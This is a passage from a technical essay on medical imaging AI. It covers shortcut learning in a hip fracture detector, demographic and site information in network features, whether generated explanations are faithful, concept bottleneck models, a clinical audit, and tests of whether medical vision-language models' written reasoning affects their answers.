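The team next reduced each X-ray to its positions along the first ten components and fitted linear classifiers to these ten numbers. The 20 targets were fracture, five patient variables such as age and a recent fall, and 14 details of the hospital process. All 20 classifiers did better than guessing. The AUC was 1.00 for telling apart the two most common scanner models. It was 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority, about the same as the 0.78 for fracture.

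### Matching sound hips to broken ones

The image classifier predicted fracture moderately well, with an AUC of 0.78, but it might have been detecting the circumstances of the X-ray instead of the break. Of the 19 other variables, 15 were associated with fracture, and a model given only the hospital details, without the image, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

Balancing the test set can show whether a fracture detector relies on which machine took the X-ray. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 hip X-rays on one machine in its emergency department, 100 of them with fractures, and 1,000 on another in its outpatient clinic, 10 of them with fractures. A detector that recognises only the machine gives every emergency X-ray the same high score and every clinic X-ray the same low one. Its AUC is 0.72, counting ties as half. If we keep all 110 X-rays with fractures, but only 100 without fractures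 from the emergency department and 10 from the clinic, half of each machine's X-rays show a fracture and the detector's AUC falls to 0.5. A detector that recognises the fracture itself should do about as well as before.

Badgeley and colleagues matched on many variables at once. They paired each fracture in the test set with the most similar unfractured hip, using a distance that combines the differences in all the variables. They used each unfractured hip at most once. Ideally, the X-ray of an 82-year-old woman who had fallen would be paired with that of another elderly woman who had fallen and, in the strictest version, had been X-rayed on the same scanner. They used the same classifier throughout.

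| Sound hips in the test set | AUC | Fractures detected | Sound hips called fractured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 | 74% | 26% |
| Random selection | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

The percentages come from counts in the preprint, which used a slightly different threshold for each row. All five test sets contain the same 207 fractures, and the classifier detects about three quarters of them each time. The sets differ only in their hips without fractures. When these resemble the fractured hips in every other recorded respect, the classifier labels most of them as fractured. The 95% confidence interval for the last AUC runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier may still have had a slight ability to detect fractures.

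This tests what the diagnosis depends on without examining the network's internals. It doesn't require finding a direction for "scanner" among the features or editing a picture convincingly. But matching several variables together doesn't show which of them the classifier relied on. Matched hips may also be harder to classify for legitimate reasons, since elderly patients who have fallen may have other bone changes that look like a fracture. That could explain a small drop in performance, but it could hardly explain a drop to chance.

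The classifier was also weak. Its network had never been trained on X-rays, the team had shrunk the images to 299 by 299 pixels, and the ten components kept only 68% of the variation in the features. Thin cracks may well have been lost, leaving the classifier little to learn from except the circumstances of the X-ray. The result shows that a respectable-looking AUC can come almost entirely from shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label without being signs of the disease, but not that a network trained thoroughly on fractures would rely more on them than on the fracture itself.

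### The Adelaide detector passes the same test

Badgeley and colleagues also ran the matching test on the Adelaide detector. Its AUC was 0.99 whether the sound hips were randomly selected or fully matched. They attributed the difference between the detectors to Adelaide's better data and design. The Adelaide patients all came from an emergency department, so their circumstances varied less, and people had checked many of the labels. The Adelaide system also cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which removes markings at the edge of the film, and kept the result at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

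This result supports Oakden-Rayner's reassurance better than the generated sentences do, because it concerns what the diagnosis depends on. The detector's AUC of 0.99 also supports it, since a shortcut would have to be almost perfectly tied to fracture to score that high, and the hospital details in New York only reached 0.89. But the Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on. The detector's features may also still contain information about the scanner, because the test only shows that its accuracy doesn't depend on the variables the team could match.

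A shortcut can mislead a doctor even when it predicts fractures well. A doctor who knows that her patient is 82 and has just fallen already suspects a fracture. If the network's score also partly reflects age and falls, she counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining their classifier's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, slightly lower than the 0.86 for a model fitted to both together. They point out that a model working without a doctor could benefit from such variables.

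### Demographic readouts and missed disease

Most studies of chest X-rays test for age, race and sex. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* showed that a probe can read these attributes, and also tested whether networks that encode them more strongly treat patients less equally. The team trained 3,456 networks on the Boston collection, varying the disease, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured how well a linear probe could read each attribute from the frozen features, and how much more often the network missed disease in one group than in another. The difference between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points.

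Networks that encoded age, race or sex more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that predict "no finding", 0.71 for race in networks that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in networks that detect collapsed lungs. These correlations are more informative than a single readout because they compare networks of the same design on the same images.

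The paper's abstract presents the results as confirmation that medical AI uses demographic shortcuts, although its main text says that a network may encode an attribute without using it. A correlation can't show whether the network uses the attribute. For example, disease may be subtler in young patients, and training settings that make a network worse at detecting subtle disease might also make age easier to read out. Difficult images probably don't fully explain the performance gaps between groups, though. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared CheXzero with three radiologists on the same 666 X-rays, and the model's gaps were significantly larger than theirs for the three findings in the main comparison.

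Some training methods narrowed the gaps in Boston with little loss of accuracy, including one that removes group information from the features. The improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. When the team tested the networks on image collections from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States, the most accurate networks in Boston were generally still the most accurate. But in five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. On average, choosing the network whose features encoded the attribute least gave a smaller gap at a new hospital than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. One possible reason is that age or race is linked to disease differently in each hospital, so a network that has learned the link at one hospital makes new mistakes at another.

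*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that removing demographic information from what a network encodes is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Encoding it may even help if the network learns the physical differences that matter for the task and doesn't depend on social categories.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* erased the linearly readable information about age, sex and race from chest X-ray features and found that this reduced the age gaps in missed disease. The team repeated its whole audit on the erased features, so the result applies to diagnostic layers that never had this information. It doesn't show what the original layers relied on.

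The same study found that a diagnostic model's scores can also reveal whether a patient was in its training data. The team trained 200 small diagnostic models on the frozen features, each on a random half of the patients, and compared each patient's scores from models trained with and without that patient. With features from RAD-DINO, a radiology network, the scores separated training patients from others with an AUC of 0.694 for linear models and 0.907 for larger ones. The two kinds of model were about equally good at diagnosis, so their diagnostic accuracy didn't reveal this difference.

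### Which hospital took the picture

Recent foundation models also encode where an image was made. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten networks for microscope images of tissue. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the medical centre with 93–99% accuracy from the features of all but one of these networks. The encoded centre also affected diagnoses. The ten-network study used classifiers that labelled each image based on the three images with the most similar features, and their errors came largely from images that were similar because they shared a centre, not a disease.

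The site where a brain scan was taken can be read out of a network even without training. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) probed two pretrained networks and an untrained copy, using a scale on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using features from the last stage, the scores for site were 0.95 and 0.93 in the pretrained networks and 0.96 in the untrained one. Even the raw scan, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points, gave 0.95. No clinical or demographic attribute scored above 0.41 at any stage of the three networks. Cleaner training data would therefore not be enough to remove information about the site, because the scans themselves contain it and even random layers preserve it.

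Rahbar also tried to remove information about the site from a network that outlines parts of the brain, by erasing the directions that encode it at all five stages of the network. The overlap with the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18, but only to 0.83 when he erased the same number of random directions. The directions that encode site also encode anatomy. This makes "what is in there is pretty sensible" harder to assess than it sounds, because a network's features may not divide into sensible ones and ones that can be discarded.

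### Probes find what their makers look for

Probes can only detect attributes that someone has labelled, so their results depend on which labels are chosen. The Adelaide team chose labels that describe fractures, so the resulting description of the features read like a radiologist's. If the team had labelled scanners and departments instead, the same features might have looked much less reassuring.

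Badgeley and colleagues' list has the same limitation. They mainly chose variables that earlier studies had linked to fracture risk, trained networks to recognise, or mentioned. The X-ray files held hundreds of other fields, most of which were technical details, such as the height of the table, or closely related to variables already on the list. All 20 chosen targets could be read out, so some of the other fields probably could be too.

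A few probes can leave most of a network's feature space unexamined. A linear probe for a yes-or-no attribute reads a single direction, so if the Adelaide team had fitted one to each of its seven descriptive labels, the probes would have covered at most seven of the 412 directions in the averaged features. The other 405 could contain almost anything, or very little if training on coarse labels left the features varying in only a few directions. Principal components help because they start from the largest differences between images instead of a chosen attribute, but someone still has to work out what each component means. Even the scanner model left 41% of the first component unexplained.

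A network's features can contain an attribute even when a probe fails to find it. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), a method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours predicted race little better than chance for almost all the networks, and a linear probe failed on some of them, but a small neural network could still predict race from their features.

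Matching is limited in the same way, because researchers can only match on what the hospital recorded. Other checks don't require anyone to name the cue in advance. Testing at a new hospital changes the machines, staff and patients at once, so a drop in accuracy can show that the model depends on something nobody had listed, though not what it is. Reviewing the model's errors can help identify it, as it did with the chest drains in the images of collapsed lungs.

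The simplest way to improve a probing study is to choose the attributes before seeing any results, include some that should be irrelevant to the diagnosis, and report every score. In the Adelaide study, that could have meant fitting one probe for displacement and another for the scanner to the same frozen features.

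## Do readouts make a medical model less of a black box?

Even when a readout has all the right controls, a doctor with an X-ray, a score of 0.88 and the sentence "There is a moderately displaced fracture" still has to decide how far to trust the score. The sentence is plausible if it convinces someone who knows about hips, but it is faithful only if it gives what the score depended on. Much of the dispute about explanations in medical AI is over whether doctors need faithful explanations or can manage with plausible ones.

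The best argument for the sentence is that it gives the doctor something to check. Oakden-Rayner compares it with a radiology report, where the description and the conclusion ought to agree. Her example of a bad report is "Irregular mass or microcalcification. No evidence of malignancy." An irregular mass is a sign of cancer, so a doctor will suspect a mistake, probably a missing "No" at the start. If the report gives a location, the doctor can also check it against the picture. A report of a broken metacarpal in the right foot must be wrong, because metacarpals are hand bones. Doctors call her about mistakes like these every month or two.

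But these are transcription errors, made after the radiologist had read the image correctly. A network's mistakes are in the decision itself, and a description exposes them only if it contradicts the decision or the image.

Features that track displacement also have some advantage over features that track nothing a radiologist would recognise. If the detector fails, its developers can use familiar terms to investigate where it went wrong. This is easy to achieve, though, since networks with no medical training can have readable features too.

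### Are people black boxes too?

Oakden-Rayner replies to critics of black-box models that people are no more transparent. Nobody knows how their own visual cortex recognises an object, and we can learn about another person's visual decisions only from what that person tells us, but no one calls radiology untrustworthy for those reasons. Gale and colleagues also grant that a doctor's description may not reflect how the decision was made.

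In *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, a 2021 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman quotes an objection from her co-blogger Keith. He concedes that people can't say exactly how they recognise a handwritten 2. But he argues that a prediction model is an abstraction people have made, like a triangle on a plane, and that we can work out what an abstraction implies even when we can't understand the world it represents. In his view, our failure to understand people is therefore no excuse for giving up on understanding models. Hullman isn't sure she grasps the distinction. She notes that a single unit of a network is simple, but that looking at single units may not be a useful way to understand what the whole network does. Her doubt seems fair, since we know all 1.4 million of the Adelaide detector's weights and still can't explain from them why it scored a particular hip as it did.

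A more useful difference is that we can experiment on a network, while with people we often have to rely on what they tell us. A team can erase a mark from an X-ray and run the detector again, knowing that nothing else has changed, whereas a radiologist would remember the first reading.

The analogy may also overstate how reliable people's explanations are. Hullman describes asking a collaborator to stop offering explanations for unexpected results. When the collaborator delivered them passionately, they seemed good enough not to question, and the team wasted time before finding a better one. A commenter under the post cites research in which people who were asked about information they had never attended to inferred their mental processes instead of remembering them.

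The comparison doesn't quite fit the Adelaide system, because a radiologist who writes a report also made the diagnosis, while the Adelaide sentences came from a second model that had learned to match a radiologist's labels. That model is more like a colleague who describes the fracture from the first doctor's notes without having asked why the first doctor thought there was one.

### A true sentence and a bad reason

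Suppose a hospital's portable X-ray machine leaves a small mark in the corner of each picture, and that patients with broken hips are often in too much pain to be moved to the main machine. A detector trained on these pictures might come to depend on the mark:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(f_1 + f_2 + 5m - 3)$$

As before, $f_1$ responds to a crack and $f_2$ to a step in the outline of the bone, while $m$ is 1 if the mark is there and 0 if not. A sentence writer works from the same features. It has learned from a radiologist's labels, which describe bones, so it ignores $m$. (The numbers are invented.)

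| Hip | Crack | Step | Mark | Score | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman of 82 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | Displaced fracture |
| The same hip, mark erased | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.12 | Displaced fracture |
| Sound hip with the mark | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | No fracture |
| Sound hip without it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | No fracture |

The woman's doctor sees a high score and a sentence that agrees with both the score and the picture. Every consistency check passes. But without the mark, her score would have been 0.12 and the detector would have missed her fracture. Training the sentence writer better wouldn't help, because even a perfect description of her hip would leave out the mark.

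The third row is more encouraging. The detector classifies a sound hip as broken, but the sentence reports no fracture, and the mismatch warns the doctor. The sentence is useful as a second opinion here because it doesn't depend on what the score depended on. The Adelaide sentence writer had learned to write "No fracture was identified on this study" for sound hips, so it could have given such warnings. Gale and colleagues don't report how often it disagreed with the detector, or which was right when they disagreed.

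A product could easily lose this benefit. If its sentence writer were trained only on fractures and ran only after the detector reported one, it would describe a fracture in the sound hip, and the doctor might spend time looking for it. *To explain or not to explain*, a paper on systems that support clinical decisions, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. The Adelaide team couldn't have detected this effect from its ratings, since every hip the doctors rated was broken.

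A heatmap might do better in this example, because it could highlight the corner of the picture. But Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* quotes the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar as saying that heatmaps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

### Explain the model, or build a different one?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that it is a mistake to start with a black box and add an explanation afterwards. If a second model reproduced the black box perfectly, we would not need the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and even one that gives nearly the same answers may use different information.

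Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. The Adelaide sentences don't even summarise the detector's predictions, because the sentence writer never learned to match its outputs.

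Rudin slightly overstates her case in saying that explanations must be wrong. Her argument applies to stand-in models that imitate a network's answers and are presented as its reasons. It doesn't rule out true statements about what would change a decision, which causal tests can supply. For example, "Without the mark, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.12" is short, true and very helpful, and it doesn't replace the detector.

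Rudin proposes using models whose form people can follow from the start. She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve its predictions. That evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables, such as the age of a cable. An X-ray is a grid of brightness values, and a person or a model must first derive features such as "displaced" from them. Rudin says that some kinds of interpretability can be built into image models without losing accuracy, but admits that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

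### Forcing the diagnosis through named attributes

The concept bottleneck model is one attempt to build it in. A network first predicts a list of attributes that people have chosen and labelled, and a small final model computes the diagnosis from that list and nothing else:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot \hat c + b)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $g$ is the network and $\hat c$ is the list of predicted attributes. In the simplest form of joint training, the algorithm reduces the diagnosis error plus a multiple of the attribute errors.

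A bottleneck model computes the diagnosis from the readout, whereas in the Adelaide model the readout was a side branch that the diagnosis could ignore. Suppose the list has only "crack" and "displacement", each with a weight of 4, and the constant is −2. If the network gives the woman 0.1 for crack and 0.9 for displacement, her score is 0.88. A doctor who reads the X-ray and disagrees about the displacement can set it to 0, which lowers the score to 0.17. The attributes faithfully explain this last step because the score is computed from them alone.

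The drawback is that the list of attributes may leave something out. If a fracture shows only as a disturbance in the grain of the bone, and the list omits this, both attributes will be near 0 and the score will be about 0.12. Developers can add more attributes, but each one needs labels. For hips this would be fairly quick, since Oakden-Rayner labelled all the fractures in under three hours and hips without fractures have no displacement to grade. Oakden-Rayner also says that teaching the detector to separate breaks inside the joint capsule from those outside improved its diagnoses "quite a bit", though there the labels were an extra task and not a bottleneck. Within one collection, Zafeiriou and colleagues' named features for prostate tissue did about as well as a probe on all the original features, which also suggests that using named attributes can sacrifice little accuracy.

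A subtler problem is leakage, where the attribute scores carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose the network gives sound hips a displacement of 0.10 if the picture has the scanner mark and 0.01 if it doesn't. A doctor would read both values as "not displaced". But a final model with a weight of 100 and a constant of −5 turns them into final scores of 0.99 and 0.02, so the diagnosis depends on the scanner mark even though the attribute is called displacement. Rounding every attribute to 0 or 1 before the final step would prevent this, but it would also discard real uncertainty about borderline cases.

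Rounding can't help if the network uses the mark to predict "displaced" itself. This is the more serious worry for hip fractures, because a displaced hip is by definition a broken one. Once the network has predicted displacement, the diagnosis is almost complete, so nearly everything that was hard to understand happens before the bottleneck. A doctor who knows that the score depended on "displaced" may still not know what that prediction was based on. Bottlenecks should be more informative for diagnoses that combine several separate signs, none of which is conclusive alone.

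### Explanations for one patient

Three years after her post, Oakden-Rayner co-wrote a much more sceptical paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021). It argues that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to achieve the goals people have for them, which are to make health workers trust AI, show how it reaches decisions and perhaps reduce bias.

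This is compatible with "what is in there is pretty sensible", which is about the network's features in general. But the rest of the post is harder to reconcile with the later paper. In the post, Oakden-Rayner recommends generated text as "a great way to convince humans that an AI system is being sensible", so that they can trust its decisions. Ghassemi and colleagues call this hope false. Oakden-Rayner seems to have changed her mind about what such sentences can do for a doctor with a patient, even if she still thinks the features are sensible.

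Babic and colleagues share the concern. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, they warn against requiring after-the-fact explanations of black-box systems. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that they think such explanations give people a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding". A recent review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still lists limited fidelity to the model's logic and too little clinical validation among the problems.

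*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximation can be worth having. It can improve a doctor's working knowledge of a system, help doctors and AI be more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. This is reasonable, and part of it is easy to test. A study could give doctors a set of X-rays that includes the detector's mistakes, show half of the doctors the sentences, and count how many mistakes each half catches. If the sentences help, that is a good reason to print them, whether or not they are faithful, but it would still be wrong to label them as the detector's reasons.

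### Is tested accuracy enough?

One might also conclude that explanations matter less than whether the system works. Doctors often use treatments that nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer, on the theory that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, people should check a system's accuracy on one specific task, compare it with the alternatives and use it only for that task, and choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand would harm patients.

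A well-known pneumonia model poses a problem for both sides. It predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, which was correct under normal care because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. But using the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have been deadly. Someone who insists on accuracy can say the error lies in using the model for a question it was never tested on. However, somebody had to notice the pattern first, which is much easier in a model that people can read.

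The comparison with aspirin is also too generous to image networks. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, whereas most tests of a detector only check its answers on stored images, where a shortcut may work as well as it did in training. Testing a detector alone also doesn't show how accurate doctors are when they use it. A slightly less accurate model could lead to better care if doctors could tell when to overrule it.

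### What an audit of the hip detector found

The Adelaide detector eventually got much of the testing that this view requires. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) compared it with five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints. The detector and the radiologists read images of the same 200 broken and 200 unbroken hips, from emergency patients whose images the detector had not trained on. The detector's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969.

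The radiologists could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", but the main analysis did not count this as finding a fracture. The team reasoned that a firm answer can spare a patient further scans and delay. When they did count it, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, so part of the detector's lead came from how the study scored these answers.

The team then ran the detector, unchanged, on 40 broken and 41 sound hips from Stanford in California. The AUC was 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, 0.62, the detector found only 75% of the fractures, compared with 95.5% in the Adelaide reader study. AUC depends only on how well the detector ranks the hips, which was still good, but the scores had shifted downwards. To find more than 95% of the Stanford fractures, the team had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, and about 12% of the sound hips were then classed as broken. They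 write that the original threshold would have made the system "clinically unusable" there. With 40 fractures, the true detection rate at the original threshold could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, still well below Adelaide's.

For different kinds of fracture, the audit gives these AUCs:

| Fractures | Number | Detector | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mildly displaced | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
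| Moderately displaced | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severely displaced | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Comminuted | 75 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

The detector did worse than the radiologists only on subtle fractures, and nine cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion from. When a radiologist reviewed the detector's ten errors, one was a clearly displaced fracture that it had classified as unbroken, even though its AUC for displaced fractures appears perfect. This can happen because a broken hip can score higher than every unbroken one and still fall below the threshold for reporting a fracture.

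Heatmaps showed that the detector tended to respond to the inner edge of the femoral neck, which forms part of Shenton's line, a curve that doctors check for breaks. It rarely responded to the outer edge, even when the bone was plainly broken there. In the missed hip, the displaced pieces happened to line up in something like an unbroken curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that this caused the detector to miss the fracture, but say that little can be determined from a single error.

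The review of errors also found that the detector was wrong on three of the six hips with abnormal bone, from Paget's disease (which disturbs the bone's structure) or a badly deformed femoral head. Its error rate across all 400 hips was 2.5%. The 50% error rate in this group is probably too high, because six hips are very few and the team defined the group after seeing the mistakes. The result is still a good reason to study more such patients before using the detector on them.

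The sentence experiment revealed none of this. It used fractures from a single hospital and tested whether the sentences described them correctly, so it could not have shown that the scores would shift in California. Fracture character was rated appropriate in 98% of the sentences, which might have led a reader to expect that the model would not miss a plainly displaced hip fracture. The sentence writer could have helped explain the missed hip, though. If it had written "severely displaced" under that X-ray, that would have meant the information reached the last layer but the final weighting failed to use it. If it had written "No fracture", that would have meant the information was probably lost earlier, or the sentence writer failed to pick it up. This would help a developer locate the fault, though it wouldn't reassure a doctor.

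### When the model writes out its reasoning

In newer systems the detector and the sentence writer are often the same model. Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text, and some write out their reasoning first. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) presents a model that imitates a radiologist's steps, and contrasts it with opaque models that offer only predictions. This is close to the hope of 2018, but such a model produces each word partly from the words it has already written, so its reasoning can affect its answer, whereas the Adelaide sentence couldn't affect the detector's score.

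Whether the reasoning does affect the answer is something one can test by changing it. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, took the written reasoning of two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, about questions on radiology images. They had another language model alter a single clinical detail, such as the side or the size of a finding, and state what the answer ought to be if the altered text were true. Then they either gave the altered text to the model as outside evidence or put it in the place of the model's own reasoning. For yes-or-no and similar questions, these are the percentages of answers that changed to fit the altered text:

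| Altered text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Given as evidence | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| In place of the model's reasoning | 73.5 | 61.6 |
| In place of the reasoning, finding present or absent | 86.0 | 74.3 |
| In place of the reasoning, left or right | 17.2 | 47.4 |

Rewording the text without changing any facts changed at most 3.3% of the answers, so the models were responding to the content. By this test, their reasoning affects their answers more often than not. But many of the alterations changed whether a finding was present, which almost gives away the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model can read "there is no effusion" and answer "no" with little reasoning. Confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong hip, but the results for left and right are much weaker and rest on only 29 and 38 questions.

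The answer also has to depend on the X-ray. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image and gave the altered text as evidence, MedGemma's answers followed the text even more often, in 68.3% of cases. So the text may well drive the answer while having little to do with the X-ray.

In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) tested that link. Three radiologists scored explanations of 300 chest X-rays from 1 to 5, without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. Explanations by human readers averaged 4.81, and those by a newer version of MedGemma averaged 4.13. In a separate test, the team blacked out the part of each image that showed the disease. MedGemma still reported 47.4% of the findings, including 75% of the collapsed lungs. Some of these answers may have been based on visible evidence, since a chest drain outside the blacked-out area would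 suggest a collapsed lung. No such evidence was available when the team asked for an interpretation without supplying an image, yet all four models in this test reported disease every time.

Training can improve part of this. Sharma and colleagues trained a model on radiologists' spoken reasoning and records of where they were looking. It reported only 4% of the blacked-out findings, compared with 19.6% for the model it started from. Training on the reasoning alone gave 6%, so most of the gain didn't need the gaze records. But the improved model was one of the four that described disease in an X-ray that didn't exist.
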